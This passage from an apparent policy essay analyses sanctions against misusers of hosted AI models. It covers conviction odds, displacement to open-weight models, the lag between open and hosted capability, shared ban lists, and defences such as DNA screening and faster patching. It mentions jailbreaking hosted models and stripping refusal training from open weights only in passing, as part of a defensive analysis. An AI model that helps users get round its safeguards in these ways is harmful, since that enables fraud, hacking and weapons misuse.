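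Prosecutors also have to prove who was using an account, and logs record only what the account did. Family members may share a laptop, and misuse of a stolen API key is logged under its owner's account. A provider can close an account on strong suspicion, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so providers can ban many people who could not be convicted.

### Which measures make punishment more certain

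Take the provider in the earlier invented example, which detects 40 per cent of misusers and identifies half of those. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people it identifies live where a willing prosecutor can reach them, and that a fifth of those end up with a conviction. The chance of a conviction is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012

or 1.2 per cent. The AI fraud bills would leave that figure where it is, since they raise only the severity of the penalty. A new offence such as the one in the Take It Down Act can raise the conviction rate, because it gives prosecutors a charge that fits. Police referrals can raise it too, by giving them cases they would never have heard of. Court orders help with identification. Microsoft used its lawsuit to turn anonymous aliases into names, and every misuser who read about it had some reason to wonder whether their own alias was safe.

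Cooperation between countries could do more than any of these against organised crime, where so many suspects are out of reach. Doubling the share of suspects whom prosecutors can reach would double the chance of conviction, but only to 2.4 per cent. By one estimate Tyler cites, perceived risk begins to affect behaviour at a much higher level, about 30 per cent. Criminal law is therefore unlikely to deter many casual misusers. It is mainly useful against the few whom a ban can't stop, such as a persistent reseller or someone planning an attack, because the police, unlike providers, can seize servers and guns.

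Lawsuits against providers may affect misusers' chances of being caught more than prosecuting misusers does, although the lawsuits don't punish them. A company facing dozens of claims over one missed referral has a strong reason to spend more on detection and on recognising banned users who return. But the plaintiffs' case against OpenAI depends on its systems having flagged the account and its staff having read the chats. If courts hold companies liable only for dangers they noticed, a provider could reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. A legal duty to run a reasonable detection system, regardless of what it finds, would avoid rewarding that.

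## Whether misusers move to open-weight models

A provider can ban, report or sue only the people who use its service. Sceptics think sanctions are therefore nearly pointless, because anyone who loses an account can download an open-weight model and run it without one. The people most worth stopping are also the most likely to switch. A bored teenager may give up after a ban, but a fraud gang or an intelligence service has the motive and money to continue. On this view, nearly all the burden of policing hosted models falls on honest users, who hand over identity documents, accept monitoring and sometimes lose their accounts by mistake.

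The sceptics can add that a banned person has more and better alternatives each year, because old open models remain available and new ones are better. The provider also can't monitor anyone who leaves, so it loses the evidence they would have left by planning a crime on its hosted model. If they plan it on their own computer instead, they may leave no evidence until the crime happens.

Hardening is also less effective when misusers move to open-weight models, as the decision rule showed, and refusals may even displace more misuse than bans do. Someone whose request is refused can keep using the hosted model for permitted work and go elsewhere only for the rest, whereas someone who is banned loses the account for all uses.

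The damage displacement does to either approach depends on how many people switch and how much harm they can do with the replacement.

### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have heard this objection for decades, usually about locks, street lights and cameras. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2017) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the 574 cases where the evaluations could look for it. In 27 per cent, crime also fell among targets that the project had not protected. When crime did move, usually less of it moved than was prevented.

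The 26 per cent is the share of checks that showed signs of displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends treating such figures only as a general guide. Evaluators also tend to look for displacement to nearby streets or similar offences, so they would miss a burglar who took up online fraud.

Research on car theft gives a better idea of when displacement happens. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which police can track after a theft. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that its arrival was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities, a smaller fall in the rest of the state, and little change in other crimes. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, theft rates fell by 50 per cent in Boston and 35 per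 cent in Newark after Lojack was introduced, though other things may have changed in those cities too. Because nothing on the outside of a US car showed whether it had Lojack, every car became riskier to steal, and the people who paid for the device received less than a tenth of the benefit.

In Mexico, thieves knew which cars had Lojack, because Ford installed it in certain models in four states and its dealers advertised the fact. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimated that the risk of theft fell by 48 per cent for the protected cars, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without Lojack, so 18 per cent of the avoided thefts had moved there. Thieves showed no clear sign of shifting to other models, probably because many wanted parts for a particular car.

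The engine immobiliser, which stops a car from starting without its key, is a closer parallel to hardening. The European Union made it compulsory in new cars from October 1998. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) compares cars built before and after the rule, and estimates that it reduced Dutch car theft by 40 per cent overall, after allowing for displacement. Their working paper, *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), reports that theft shifted substantially to older, less protected cars in the first ten years, but finds no evidence of a shift to motorcycles. A British Home Office study found much the same pattern across countries. According to Russell Webster's summary, immobilisers did little at first because thieves turned to older cars, and theft dropped steeply once most cars had them.

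Policing hosted AI models is more like Lojack in Mexico than in Boston, because anyone can tell a hosted model from a downloaded one. Among hosted services, it may be more like Boston, since a misuser can't easily tell which providers monitor well. Strict monitoring by a few companies could therefore deter some misuse at the others, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Displacement is probably easier with AI than with cars, because a fraudster hardly cares which model wrote an email, whereas a thief who needs a Ford door can't use a Nissan one. Thieves also had fewer unprotected cars to choose from each year as owners scrapped old ones, but open-weight models remain available as new ones are released. The booter market recovered within weeks of each large seizure, which suggests that online customers can find substitutes quickly.

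### Misusers who use several models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that more of the malicious operations OpenAI disrupted seemed to be using several models. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for a video generator apparently made by another company, so it was combining tools rather than replacing one with another. People using a group of Chinese-language accounts to write phishing emails asked ChatGPT how they might automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead.

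The third example involved two hosted services. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z, and Anthropic later exposed an operation linked to the same actor. The actor may have moved to Claude after losing ChatGPT, or may have been using both, as Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) interpreted it. Axios also reported that most of these actors were using ChatGPT to improve methods they already had. If they lose access, such actors can also carry on without AI.

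A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes closer to what the sceptics describe. In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and locally run open-weight models. According to these reports, teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not verify this. It also could not tell whether another model had planned the campaign or the staff had done it themselves.

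In this case, the user went elsewhere after a refusal, before OpenAI had banned the account. OpenAI learned of the campaign because the user returned. This is a reason to monitor what people do after a refusal, even when the refusal doesn't stop them.

The user's return also counts somewhat against the sceptics' view. An organisation that apparently had open-weight models on its own computers still brought its confidential reports to an American company for editing, perhaps because ChatGPT wrote better or was more convenient. Other misusers have also gone to some trouble to use hosted models when free ones existed. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen access key, and Storm-2139's customers used stolen access to Microsoft's service. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported on two criminal chatbots sold as WormGPT, one running on Mixtral, an open-weight model,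 and the other on Grok, a hosted one.

The cases show that some misusers have alternatives and that some still prefer hosted models. They can't be used to estimate what share of banned users switch, because OpenAI sees only those who return to ChatGPT.

### How far open-weight models trail

The attraction of switching depends on how good the open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open models on a general index and looked for the day on which a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. For cyber skills there are two estimates, one by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and one by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on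 Cyber?*

| Date of estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind the best public hosted models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (the best US model) | 177 days | Raschka |
| October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 6–7 months | Barry |
| July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
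| May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |

The gap is therefore about three or four months in general ability and perhaps six in hacking. AISI measured a hacking gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so that gap seems to have narrowed. None of the estimates covers biology, where misusers who switch to open-weight models could do the most harm.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the best closed models built exploits that took full control of the target for about 20 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 built no such exploits. In a simulated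 attack on a company network with no active defenders, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which a misuser can't do. A misuser chooses between an open model that will help and a stronger hosted model that may refuse, or that answers less accurately when jailbroken, as Claude Opus 4 did in Cunningham and colleagues' tests. Better hardening therefore makes open models more attractive even if the gap in raw ability stays the same.

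How much the lag matters also depends on the crime. Open models have long been able to write a convincing scam email, so for that purpose a fraudster loses almost nothing by switching. Someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software wants the best model available. For crimes like that, suppose that the harm a model makes possible doubles every T months, and open models trail by L months. A person who switches can then do a fraction

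u = 2^(−L/T)

of the harm they could have done with the hosted model. If T is 12, a three-month lag gives u = 0.84, and a lag of six and a half months gives 0.69. On those invented assumptions, switching costs the misuser something, but not very much.

### What it takes to run one

At their developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network in AISI's tests cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. The open models were cheaper, so price is clearly not what keeps misusers on American services.

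But those prices are for access through the developer's own service, which requires an account with a company that can keep logs. Running a private copy of a leading model is harder. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each, so the model needs at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. Buying that hardware costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, although people can compress the model or rent the chips. Even Moonshot ran short of computing power. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

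Most people who switch to a top open model will therefore probably run it on someone else's computers. Once the weights are public, any company can host the model, and the host could monitor its customers and ban them as OpenAI does. But a small host that competes on price has little reason to employ investigators, and no host can police a customer who rents bare machines and installs the model privately. Still, the sceptics' scenario of a download that nobody can observe applies to only some users of open-weight models.

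It fits smaller models best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI within a year. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer can privately run a model about as capable as the best hosted model of late 2025. In the formula above, a 12-month lag gives u = 0.5.

Skill is a weaker barrier than money, because one competent person can set up a model and sell access to hundreds of people who couldn't do it themselves. The WormGPT sellers did roughly that. Police can then target such sellers, as they did booter operators.

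### Safeguards that come with the weights

Users can often undo an open-weight model's refusal training, but AISI's testers had little need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro's few refusals barely slowed them, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with, though GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

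Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents relevant to biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The models still hadn't recovered much of the missing knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text, though they could use dangerous information in the prompt. Filtering is the most promising way to harden an open model because it doesn't depend on the user leaving a safeguard in place. But, as Redwood conceded, it probably wouldn't work for hacking, and it doesn't prevent misuse if another developer releases an unfiltered model.

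### How much displacement reduces the benefit

Suppose that 100 misusers of a hosted model do 10 units of harm each, or 1,000 in total, and that sanctions drive off 60 of them. If none of the 60 switched to another model, harm would fall by 60 per cent. If 70 per cent of them switch to an open model that allows only 6 units of harm each, the 40 who stay do 400 units and the 42 who switch do 252. The total is then 652, a fall of about 35 per cent. If the open model is just as useful to them as the hosted one, the 42 do 420 units and harm falls by only 18 per cent.

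In general, if m is the share of misusers driven off, s is the share of those who switch, and u is the harm a switcher can do relative to before, then

fall in harm = m × (1 − s × u)

The formula is the same whether a ban or a refusal drove them off.

| Share of the 60 who switch | Harm each can still do | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −60% |
| 20% | 6 | −53% |
| 70% | 6 | −35% |
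| 70% | 10 | −18% |
| 100% | 10 | No change |
| 70% | 15 | +3% |

The last row is possible because a hosted model that keeps refusing might be less useful to a criminal than a weaker one that never refuses. If s × u is greater than 1, driving misusers away increases harm. If instead AI misuse moved as little as Mexican car theft did, s × u would be 0.18 and harm would fall by 49 per cent.

The arithmetic also supports the sceptics' point about innocent people. Suppose the policy that drives off the 60 also shuts out 2,000 honest users. Without displacement, it shuts out about three honest users for each unit of harm it prevents. With the weaker open model the figure is nearly six, and with an equally good one it is 11. A policy that seemed worthwhile could therefore stop being so, even if the provider runs it just as well as before.

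These numbers should differ a great deal between crimes, so a single figure for all misuse would average cases that have little in common. For scam emails, u is close to 1, so the benefit depends almost entirely on how many fraudsters are too lazy to switch or gain too little from scams to bother. For the most advanced hacking, u is lower, at least for some months.

### Moving between hosted providers

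A banned user may find it easier to open an account with another company than to set up an open model. The A2Z actor may have done this. OpenAI gave Anthropic the tip about the Kenyan operation, and says it also shared indicators with industry partners in several of the cyber cases in its October 2025 report.

A shared ban list would let one provider's ban take effect at every provider that uses the list. If each of five providers takes 21 days to notice a misuser, someone who moves from one to the next has 105 days of access without a shared list and 21 days with one. The list would work only if the companies could recognise the same person, so it would suit providers that check identity documents much better than those that know only an email address. It would not stop misusers from using open-weight models, and might send more of them there.

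Sharing bans would also spread mistakes. In the earlier example of a detector with human review, a provider banned 81 misusers and 50 innocent people. If four other companies copied those bans automatically, the 50 would be locked out of all five services, perhaps without knowing which company to complain to. Banking already has this problem. In Britain, a fraud marker in the Cifas database can stay on a person's record for up to six years, and people who have one often struggle to open an account anywhere. A list shared by rivals could also concern competition authorities, particularly if it grew to include people banned for commercial reasons, such as using a model to develop a competing product.

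Companies could get most of the benefit by sharing names as leads to investigate. Technology companies have used a programme called Lantern since 2023 to exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, and each company investigates the signals and decides for itself what to do. Suppose a second provider receives the 131 names in the example, and its own reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the misusers and clear 95 per cent of the innocent. It bans about 73 misusers and two or three innocent people, so only about 3 per cent of its bans are mistaken. Copying the list would ban about eight more misusers, but 38 per cent of the bans would be mistaken, as at the first provider. This estimate assumes that the two sets of reviewers make different mistakes, though both might mistake a virologist for a misuser.

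Sharing leads seems justified for serious misuse that a person has reviewed, if the entries expire and the people listed can find out who added them. It is much harder to justify for the millions of automated bans.

### Defences that work against any model

Many sceptics would rather spend the money on protecting misusers' targets. A defence that blocks the crime works whichever model the criminal used.

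For example, ChatGPT's refusal did not prevent the campaign against Takaichi, but the operator reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had few or no views. The campaign might have failed anyway, but the platforms could act against it without knowing how it was planned.

The usual proposal for biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A manufacturer compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks the customer if it finds a match. This means a small number of DNA buyers have to identify themselves, instead of everyone who asks a chatbot about virology. Screening has gaps, because not all manufacturers do it and not every attack requires ordered DNA. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues also reported in 2025 that screening software missed many toxins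 that AI tools had redesigned. After an update, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The software will need continual updates, as chatbot filters do, but each update protects against users of every model.

The equivalent for hacking is to shorten the wait between publishing a software fix and delivering it to users, which would help against any attacker. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. No ban or identity check at OpenAI or Anthropic could have prevented this, because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model.

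Restricting hosted models is still useful when fixes arrive faster. Suppose attackers need three days to exploit a published fix and users get the update after 14. Users are then exposed for 11 days. If restrictions push attackers onto a weaker model and double the time they need, users are exposed for eight days. If there are no restrictions but the developer delivers the update in four days, they are exposed for one. With both, users get the update before attackers can exploit the fix. AISI similarly argues that the overall lag between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to prepare before comparable open ones appear.

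Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls that overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This objection seems right for hospitals, which often run old equipment that nobody can update quickly, but it seems weaker for browsers that update themselves.

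Each kind of harm also needs its own defence of this sort, and for some there is no obvious place to put one. Someone planning a shooting with a gun they already own doesn't need to order DNA or exploit a software flaw. If they discuss the plan with a hosted chatbot, the provider may be the only one able to notice.
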